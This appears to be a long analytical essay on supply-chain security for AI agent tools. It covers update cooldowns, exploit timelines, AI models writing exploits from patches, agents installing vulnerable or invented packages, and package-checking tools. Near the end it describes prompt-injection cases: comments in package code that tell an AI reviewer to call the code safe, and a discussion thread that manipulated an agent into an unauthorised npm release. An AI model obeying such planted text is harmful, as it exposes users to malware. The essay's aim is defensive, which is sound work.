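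Studying malicious releases requires a different design, because even a sample of 1,000 servers might not include one in a year. Researchers could take packages that attackers have already hijacked, such as the 1,654 npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's collection, pair each with a similar package that was not hijacked, and compare their health signals from the day before each attack. Popular packages might well be attacked more often, even though DepScope's formula gives them higher scores, since axios and LiteLLM were valuable targets because so many people used them.

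Even an accurate prediction would not prove that improving a tool's health makes it safer. To test that, researchers could randomly choose half of a group of servers, offer their developers tested updates for every outdated dependency, and attack all the servers again a year later.

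## Is it safer to update at once or to wait?

A new release of a package may contain malicious code, or it may repair a flaw in the installed version. An owner who waits before installing it is safer in the first case and less safe in the second. People disagree about which danger is greater.

*Patch Fast, But Let It Bake* (Heffner, 2026) argues for delaying routine updates. The malicious axios release infected its first victim about 89 seconds after it appeared, and only people who took the newest version could have been affected that quickly. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* replies that a flawed version endangers users from the day they install it until they install a fix, so every day of waiting prolongs the danger.

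### How soon attackers use a flaw

Google measures the average time between the release of a fix and the first attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before the fix was released.

This average is a poor measure of the risk of waiting. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months, before there was a fix to install, can pull it below zero. But when attacks are already under way, any delay after the fix appears is especially dangerous.

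VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the whole distribution of times between the publication of a flaw's CVE record and the first evidence of its exploitation.

| Time to first known exploitation | Found in 2025 | Found in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
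| More than a year | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |

The median time to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old. The share exploited within a month hardly changed, going from 38.0% to 38.6%, so the lower median doesn't necessarily mean that attackers are getting faster.

The count for 1–31 days matters more to someone considering a short delay. It reached 75 in six months, compared with 80 in all of 2025, so the rate nearly doubled. Some of this increase may be because organisations now publish CVE records sooner, so that some attacks that would once have come before the record come just after it. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, concludes that early exploitation is holding steady, with roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days, about as many as in the earlier periods used for comparison.

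Pogorelec's figure of 71% exploited within a week of disclosure is far higher than VulnCheck's. Even excluding flaws more than a year old, only 55% of those VulnCheck counted were exploited within a month, so the two counts must use different samples or definitions.

Some of the fastest attacks hit software related to agent tools. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a program for building agents, 20 hours after disclosure. For Marimo, a Python notebook program, it took 9 hours and 41 minutes. VulnCheck's list for the first half of 2026 has 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including LiteLLM and the MCP server testing tool MCPJam Inspector.

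### The chance that a given flaw is exploited

All these times describe only flaws that attackers exploited. Most flaws are never exploited, so the median time can be short even when the risk from any one new flaw is very small. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median time from publication to a listing in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5, but that attackers exploited only 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025. If half of those attacks came within five days, the chance that a newly disclosed flaw was exploited that soon was about 0.4%.

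VulnCheck's figures lead to a similar answer. Its 495 exploited flaws equal 1.4% of the CVE records published in the same six months, which implies about 35,000 records. Roughly 200 of the flaws were exploited within a month, which is about 0.6% of those records, or one in 180. That is the chance that a flaw is used to attack anyone in the world, so the chance for a particular owner is smaller.

Most organisations also take much longer to update than a normal cooldown lasts. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. A company that takes three months to patch would gain far more by updating every week than by dropping a three-day cooldown.

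### Exploits written from patches

Once a fix is public, anyone can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Turning that knowledge into a working attack used to take experts weeks. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI has removed this delay by giving several models 18 security fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript.

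For each fix, the model received the changed code, the component's name, a severity rating, and working copies of the program from before and after the change, but not the advisory. An exploit counted as successful only if it could read a protected file on the old version but not on the new one.

Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, found ways to crash the old version for 14 of the 18 fixes and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Two of the weaker models built one exploit each, and another built two. The researchers had turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so ordinary customers would have had more trouble building exploits with them.

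In a second test, the models received 21 Windows fixes with the advisories but no source code. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

Anthropic sells these models and has an interest in showing how capable they are. An attacker would also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. Every change the models received was a security fix, while someone watching npm would first have to pick out the fixes from thousands of ordinary releases.

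In other ways, packages are easier targets than browsers. Most npm and PyPI code is readable text, and an attacker can exploit a flaw like the one in mcp-remote with just a crafted address instead of an elaborate attack on the computer's memory.

Attackers have begun to use AI in this way. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google discovered a system built to analyse patches and write exploits for the flaws they fix. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from an investment firm, describes an August attack on printer-management software. One person directed a few hundred AI agents, which wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The first break-in came less than four hours after they started, and the campaign reached 395 organisations. An organisation that waited a week to install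 a fix could easily have been among them.

Attackers sometimes don't need the patch to find an exploit. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found one from only a rough idea of the flaw, before the public fix was available.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI has already changed the overall risk. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. But Greig reports that by September 2026, Google's researchers had found that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation. They also thought attackers might find it easier to use AI on known flaws than to discover new ones. Garrity found that early exploitation was steady, but had data only up to June, before the attack on the printing software. AI has probably removed most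 of the delay for an attacker who has chosen a target, but nobody has shown that many attackers are choosing obscure packages.

### Comparing the two dangers

A simple formula shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an owner would otherwise install every release as soon as it appears. Waiting one day pays if

*m* × (1 − *s*) × *H*ₘ > *v* × *f* × *H*ᵥ

The left side is the harm that waiting avoids, where *m* is the share of releases that are malicious, *s* is the share of malicious releases still online after a day, and *H*ₘ is the harm one malicious release does. The right side is the harm that waiting adds, where *v* is the share of releases that fix a serious flaw, *f* is the chance of being attacked through that flaw during the day, and *H*ᵥ is the harm of such an attack.

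In Santos-Grueiro's sample of past attacks, *s* is about 5 in 41, so waiting a day avoids about 88% of malicious releases. Nobody has good estimates of the other values. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the comparison, with the two harms weighted equally.

| | Calendar server on a laptop | Web service open to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious releases (*m*) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
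| Releases that fix a serious flaw (*v*) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance of attack during the day (*f*) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Compromises avoided per million releases | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Compromises added per million releases | 0.01 | 50 |
| **Safer choice** | **Wait** | **Update at once** |

The answer depends mostly on the chance of attack. The 1 in 1,000 assumed for the web service is fairly pessimistic. VulnCheck's figures imply that attackers are exploiting about 1 in 300 flaws by the day the CVE record appears, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 assumes that they would reach this particular service within a day in about a third of those cases. Relative harm matters too. If a malicious release did six times as much damage as an attack through a flaw, waiting would be slightly better for the web service as well.

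The first day of waiting also helps much more than later ones. In the same sample, waiting six more days would have kept out only four more of the 41 malicious releases, and the owner would have gone without any fix meanwhile. For the laptop, waiting a week is still worthwhile under these assumptions because the chance of attack is so small. An owner who is unsure should start with one day.

*Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* uses a more detailed model and reaches a result less favourable to waiting. It assumes a project's packages have 25 newly disclosed flaws and 0.1 malicious releases a year, and the team updates weekly. Under these assumptions, an eight-day cooldown is worthwhile only if one compromise does as much harm as about 12,000 days of exposure to a known flaw. The essay says most teams are "nowhere close" to that ratio and recommends waiting no more than a day, except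 where a compromise would be catastrophic.

A day of exposure usually does no harm, so the ratio is less extreme than it sounds. If an attack through a flaw is as bad as a malicious release, a ratio of 12,000 corresponds to a daily chance of attack of 1 in 12,000. The model's eight-day cooldown adds seven days of exposure, which brings the total added chance to about 0.06% for each flaw. Attackers use only about 0.6% of new flaws against anybody in the first month, so the owner would have to be a victim in about one in ten of those cases before the cooldown did more harm than good. That rate is plausible for a popular web service but not for a program on a laptop.

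The essay's assumption of weekly updates also makes the cooldown look less useful, because a team that updates weekly already waits several days for most releases. By contrast, a server newly started with `npx` may install a release within minutes. If a server installed every release immediately and the essay's other assumptions stayed the same, the break-even ratio would fall from about 12,000 to about 2,500.

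The essay favors installing new releases quickly and trying them on a test system before using them in production. This is a good way to find updates that break things, but it is less useful against malware that steals passwords, because the test system or the developer's computer may contain valuable passwords.

### Exempting security updates from the delay

As a compromise, Heffner recommends installing fixes for exploited flaws immediately and delaying routine updates. GitHub's Dependabot does much the same, but its three-day delay doesn't apply to any update that fixes a flaw with a published advisory, exploited or not.

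The formula shows why this helps. Once an advisory confirms that a release fixes a serious flaw, its *v* is 1. For the web service, waiting a day would then add 1,000 compromises per million such releases and prevent fewer than nine.

*Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* describes a counterexample to Heffner's claim that all the main tools exempt security updates. A cooldown in the Python installer uv hides every newer release, including security fixes. A separate audit program then flags the installed version as vulnerable, while uv reports that no fixed version exists. The project's checks keep failing until the cooldown ends or someone exempts the package by hand.

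People tend to leave such exemptions in place, so the package has no cooldown when a malicious release arrives. Cargo, Rust's package manager, has a better, experimental design. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), the developer requests one exact version, as in `cargo update foo --precise 1.5.10`, and Cargo records it in the lockfile, but the cooldown still applies to later releases.

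### Fixes without an advisory

The exemption works only if an advisory exists when the fix comes out, and often none does. In about 82% of cases in the Maven study by Hasan and colleagues, the fixed version came out before the flaw appeared in the NVD. A tool that relies on advisories would treat most of these fixes as routine updates and hold them back.

A cooldown of a few days did little harm when attackers learned about flaws from advisories, because it usually ended before the advisory appeared. The Firefox experiment weakens this case for waiting, because the models built their exploits without an advisory.

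For the web service, if the exemption lets through only the 18% of fixes whose flaws are already public, about 4% of the remaining releases would still fix a serious flaw. Waiting a day to install those releases would be safer only if the daily chance of attack through such an unannounced flaw were below about 1 in 4,700. The chance seems likely to be that low for a package that few people use. That is much less certain for a popular web framework, because attackers have good reason to run every new release through a model.

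Owners can't safely skip the wait for every release whose notes mention security, because an attacker can write those notes. Maintainers can help by publishing the advisory together with the fix. This alerts attackers too, but hiding the purpose of a fix protects users less than it did when reading patches took an expert's time.

### Could attackers abuse the exemption?

An attacker who has stolen a maintainer's account could try to pass off a malicious release as an urgent fix. If the exemption depends on advisories, a false claim in the release notes won't be enough. The attacker could instead look for a real flaw in the package, perhaps with AI, and report it. The advisory would be accurate, but the release that fixed the flaw could also contain malware.

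An attacker could more easily exploit an existing advisory. If the advisory lists version 2.3.0 as the fix for a flaw, a tool that waives the cooldown for 2.3.0 and every later version would also accept a malicious 2.3.1 published an hour ago. Tools should therefore waive the cooldown only for the exact version listed as the fix.

A tool could also require an exempted release to have the same provenance as earlier ones. This would block some malicious releases from stolen accounts but delay some real fixes. Santos-Grueiro describes how the maintainers of uuid, a popular npm package, fixed a flaw in three older release lines on 29 April 2026. They published two of the fixes through their trusted publisher and the third, version 13.0.1, by hand. pnpm's `no-downgrade` rule blocks 13.0.1, and the maintainers did not publish a replacement that the rule accepts until 4 May. If attackers are already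 exploiting a flaw, a person should check with the maintainers and approve the exact version instead of waiting for a replacement.

### What to do about packages A and C

Updating Package A now doesn't conflict with a cooldown, because every version that fixes its flaw is already old enough to pass one. Even if the fix had come out this morning, waiting a day would have been reasonable, because the server never calls the flawed function and the chance of attack is close to zero.

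Package C is six hours old and already installed on the server. If the release is malicious, it may have stolen the owner's keys by now, and a cooldown can only affect future installations. The owner should still set one before the next fresh start, so that the installer chooses the previous version until C is a day old.

The exception is if C fixes a serious flaw in that previous version, because going back would restore the flaw. C has already stayed up longer than the typical malicious release, so waiting the remaining 18 hours offers less protection than waiting a full day would. If an advisory names C as the fix and strangers can reach the flaw, for example by sending a calendar invitation, the owner should keep C. If there is no advisory, the owner can read the list of changes, but a vague mention of "security improvements" is not a good enough reason to skip the wait.

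## Can AI agents choose and check packages themselves?

The advice so far assumes that a person decides what to install. Often the decision is now made by a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands to finish a programming task. Coding agents write many MCP servers and other agent tools, and they install packages while they work. Bloom Security reports up to about 350 agent installations a month on a developer's computer, so a person is unlikely to look at each one.

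### Versions that agents chose in 2025

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people, using pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. Agents wrote 33,596 of the requests and people wrote 6,618. The requests contained 117,062 dependency changes, 53,277 of them by agents. For each version that an agent or person added or updated to, the researchers checked whether a database already listed a vulnerability in it when the request was opened.

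| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Versions added or updated to | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those with a patched version available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Share of those that needed a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that removed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Removed minus introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

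Agents were 1.5 times as likely as people to choose a vulnerable version, though the difference was only about eight in every thousand choices. The vulnerable versions they chose were also harder to fix, because the fix more often required a new major version, which can break the program. The vulnerable versions people chose more often had critical flaws than those agents chose.

The last two rows probably make agents look worse than they are. People's requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, while agents' averaged fewer than two, so the two groups were probably doing different work. Deleting a vulnerable package also counted as removing a vulnerability, and deletions made up a larger share of people's changes. Singla and colleagues did not know whether the tasks were comparable and offered the human figures only as context.

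*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) used the same dataset but kept only the 26,760 agent requests in that dataset's most common languages. Only 345 of them (1.3%) added a new dependency, but those added 2,128 packages in total, about six each. Agents specified a version for 75% of the packages they added. Much of the variety in packages came from a few requests that created whole new projects, so an agent that builds an MCP server from scratch probably chooses many more packages than one that edits existing code.

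The 1.3% may be too low. Singla and colleagues' percentages imply that agents added about 24,000 dependencies in largely the same requests, 11 times as many as in the study that found the 1.3%. A few extra languages are unlikely to explain the gap, so the two studies must have counted additions differently.

### Tests of 2026 models

Newer agents do better in some package ecosystems than in others. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 programming tasks, running each task three times. Each task described a feature without naming a package. The table shows how many runs declared an outdated version, excluding runs in which the agent never used the expected package.

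| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| **All** | **42 of 146 (29%)** | **54 of 139 (39%)** |

The npm and PyPI rows matter most for agent tools, which are mostly written in JavaScript or Python. The agents chose no outdated versions there because they usually ran an installation command that looks up the newest one. GitHub Actions, the reusable steps in GitHub's automated workflows, have no such command, so both agents wrote versions from memory. They asked for version 4 of one common step when 7.0.1 was available. Mistakes in workflows can be serious, since the LiteLLM attackers got in through an unpinned scanner in a build system.

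An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and some of these choices were deliberate. For a project that had to run on an old version of Java, both agents usually chose an old version of the Kotlin language that still supported it.

Models that can't look anything up do much worse. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* asked ten models to write Python programs for 1,000 Stack Overflow questions and to state each package's version. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks included at least one vulnerable version. The tasks covered only packages that had been vulnerable at some point, so the rate for ordinary programs would be lower. In most cases the flaw was public before the model's training data ended, which suggests that newer training data alone would not solve the problem.

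Agents also install vulnerable versions when a project's files tell them to. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands. They asked each agent to set up projects that specified old versions of ten popular packages, all with published vulnerabilities. The agents installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs. Claude Opus 4.8, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, named the flaw in 28 of its 30 runs, but only after installing the package. A warning at that point is still useful for an old flaw, which does nothing until somebody exploits it, but would be too late for a malicious release.

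The models could catch more vulnerable versions than they did by default. When Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every version against known vulnerabilities, it refused one vulnerable package in all 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. Warning other models only about untrusted sources did not change the versions they installed.

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* found that a similar instruction barely helped, lowering the share of affected tasks by at most 2.2 percentage points. The tests differed in that Sonnet had to recognise one bad version it was shown, while the other models had to recall a safe version of every package they used.

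### Package names that models invent

A model can also suggest a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker registers that name and uploads malware under it, anyone who follows the model's suggestion installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist, using models from 2023 and 2024. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

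Churilov gave the same prompts to five models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November. The rates ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures leave out some false alarms that the earlier 5.2% may include, such as names that programmers correctly use in their code but that differ from the name of the package to install. Before these corrections, the rates were 4.6% to 6.1%, so commercial models have hardly improved. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones, though Churilov warns that smaller open models may still do much worse.

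These models had no tools. An agent that tries to install an invented package normally gets an error and can look for the right name, so the danger depends on whether somebody has already registered the invented name. Of the 2,282 names in Churilov's data, people registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If a model invents 4.4% of the packages it names and people have since registered 1.1% of those invented names, about one suggestion in 2,000 leads to a package registered under an invented name, and many of these packages may be harmless.

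A careful attacker could do better than that average because all five models invented the same 104 names, which made up 42% of the invented mentions. The registries block some of these names, but Churilov estimates that collecting such a list costs only about $1,160 in model use. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malware the registries removed.

*'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers used names invented by AI to run their own code through popular AI assistants. A bad name can also come from documentation. Some websites publish a file called `llms.txt` to guide AI agents, and TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found 120 domains whose files referred to things nobody had claimed. In one case, the researchers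 registered a package name that a company's documentation mentioned. Within an hour, a large company's coding agent had contacted their server, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026).

The usual advice is to check that a package exists before installing it, but this fails once an attacker has registered the name. Even without an attacker, the name may belong to the wrong package. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented package names, and all four existed on PyPI. A model asked for a program that extracts tables from PDF files may suggest `tabula`, which formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. An agent therefore has to compare the package's description with the task, and should be suspicious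 if the package is new and has almost no users.

### Giving agents live package data

A more ambitious remedy is to give the agent current information about each package. Socket, one of the companies that sells health scores, offers an MCP server that does this. Anthropic's *Socket* (2026), a page in its directory of connectors for Claude, describes a tool called `depscore` that rates packages from npm, PyPI and other registries from 0 to 100 in five areas, including vulnerabilities and maintenance. The page gives no evidence that agents choose better packages with it, but researchers have run controlled tests of simpler versions with good results.

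*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* tested adding a list of recommended versions to the prompt, usually the newest release of each package without a known vulnerability. The share of GPT-5.4's tasks with a vulnerable version fell from 46.2% to 10.9%. For Llama 4 Scout, which did worst of the ten models when given the list, it fell from 51.7% to 27.6%. Some of the remaining risk came from packages the models added that were not on the list.

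Retrieved data helps small models less reliably. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave eight small open models information from the package registries. The rate of invented package names fell in 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language.

Sharma and colleagues' program, YUL, checks a package in its registry whenever the agent tries to add it to a project's files as a dependency, whether or not the model requests a check. If the version is outdated or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and shows the agent what to correct. With YUL, Opus ended up with the newest version in 39 of the 42 cases where it had first chosen an outdated one, and DeepSeek did in 52 of 54.

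Bagmar and Saraf built a similar check that runs before each `pip install` command. It looks for misspelled names, untrusted sources and known vulnerabilities, and it stopped 10 of the 11 attacks they tried. They had designed it for those attacks, so it would probably catch a smaller share of new ones. It raised false alarms about only 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded Python packages.

An automatic check has a large advantage over a tool like `depscore`, which helps only if the model calls it and acts on the result. npm already prints a warning when it installs a package with a known vulnerability. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, Opus 4.8 passed this warning on to the user in all 20 runs, but GPT-5.5 did so in only one of 20.

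Automatic checks can still enforce the wrong rule. YUL requires the newest version, which conflicts with a cooldown. In the calendar server, it would correctly move package A to 2.6.0, but also reject an exact pin on the previous version of package C and send the agent to the six-hour-old release. During the axios attack, it could have directed agents to the malicious version. A better rule would require the newest version that has no known vulnerability and is older than the cooldown.

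The agent also has to accept the check's advice. YUL often recommended versions newer than anything in DeepSeek's training data, and in 11 runs DeepSeek flagged the message as a possible prompt injection. It sometimes verified the advice and accepted it, but in one case it maintained that a real version did not exist. Opus never flagged the messages this way, probably because Claude Code labels them as coming from a check that the user installed, while DeepSeek's harness presented them as ordinary errors. If a model is trained to distrust text from its tools, it is therefore important to show which messages it can trust.

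### The checking tool is another dependency

A tool that checks packages contains packages of its own, so adding one gives attackers another target. In the LiteLLM attack, for example, a security scanner was compromised. Anthropic warns that it "cannot verify that" the connectors in its directory "will work as intended or that they won't change". *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* confirmed 24 published vulnerabilities in MCP software as of February 2026, affecting clients and development kits as well as servers.

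This is a better reason to confine the checker than to do without one. A checker needs package names and versions and a connection to its database, but not the owner's files or keys. The owner can also restrict it to blocking packages, so that it can never waive the cooldown or another check. A compromised checker that approves everything would then leave the owner about as safe as having no checker. It could still recommend a malicious package, so an agent should treat any package it suggests like any other new dependency.

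### AI review of package code

The best argument for involving agents is that they can read far more code than people will. Few owners would read the source of 77 packages before starting a server, and Bagmar and Saraf cite research in which developers judged dependencies by reputation instead of reading them. AI already finds many of the vulnerabilities that researchers publish, and the same ability could help an agent examine a package that has no advisories because nobody has looked at it.

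In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, a project's instructions told the agent to install a package from an untrusted server. Opus 4.8 downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and read the code. It found that the package searched for environment variables whose names contained words such as "KEY" or "TOKEN" and sent them to another address, so Opus 4.8 refused to continue.

Agents don't do this consistently. On the same project, Opus refused to install a malicious package in all 10 runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with Copilot CLI, a different harness. In a separate test with the same package, Sonnet 4.6 installed it every time. When the user then asked for a quick security review, Sonnet found the problem in all 10 runs, but the malicious code had already run. A harness could require that review before installation.

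Attackers can respond by adding text meant to mislead the AI reviewer. A comment in the code could claim that a security team has approved it, or instruct the model to report that the package is safe. *CASHEWS* (2026), which describes a program that prepares npm packages for AI malware detectors, assumes that attackers will include such text. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Amazon's warning that attackers are beginning to probe AI systems that work with code.

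Wes (2026), in *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer*, a security newsletter, does not know how often text inside a package has changed a real reviewer's verdict, but points to a related attack that succeeded. An attacker used text in a public discussion thread to manipulate an agent with access to a project's build system, which led to an unauthorised npm release of Cline, a coding agent. The manipulated agent was not reviewing a package.

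Attackers can also hide malware by splitting it across packages. Wes describes attacks in which one package held encrypted content and another held the code to decrypt it, so each looked fairly ordinary alone. An agent that reads the whole dependency tree has a better chance of connecting the parts than a scanner that examines one package at a time. But the agent can't find code that the attackers plan to put on an outside server later.

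False alarms may be a bigger everyday problem than manipulation. Harmless packages contain many of the same patterns as malicious ones, as *CASHEWS* notes, since plenty of ordinary programs read environment variables and contact servers. If a reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of harmless packages, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm when installing 77 packages would be

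1 − (1 − 0.01)⁷⁷ ≈ 54%

An owner who got a warning at every second installation would soon ignore the warnings. Reading only what has changed since the last approved version should produce fewer of them, because most of the 77 packages will be the same as before.

The reviewing agent should have no keys and no tools that can change anything, so that a package that manipulates it can do as little harm as possible. As with the checker, its approval should never shorten a cooldown. It could review code during the cooldown. For package C, it would compare the new release with the previous one during the remaining 18 hours and alert the owner if, say, a package that formats dates had started to open network connections. Package B hasn't changed in five years, so the agent would have to read it only once.
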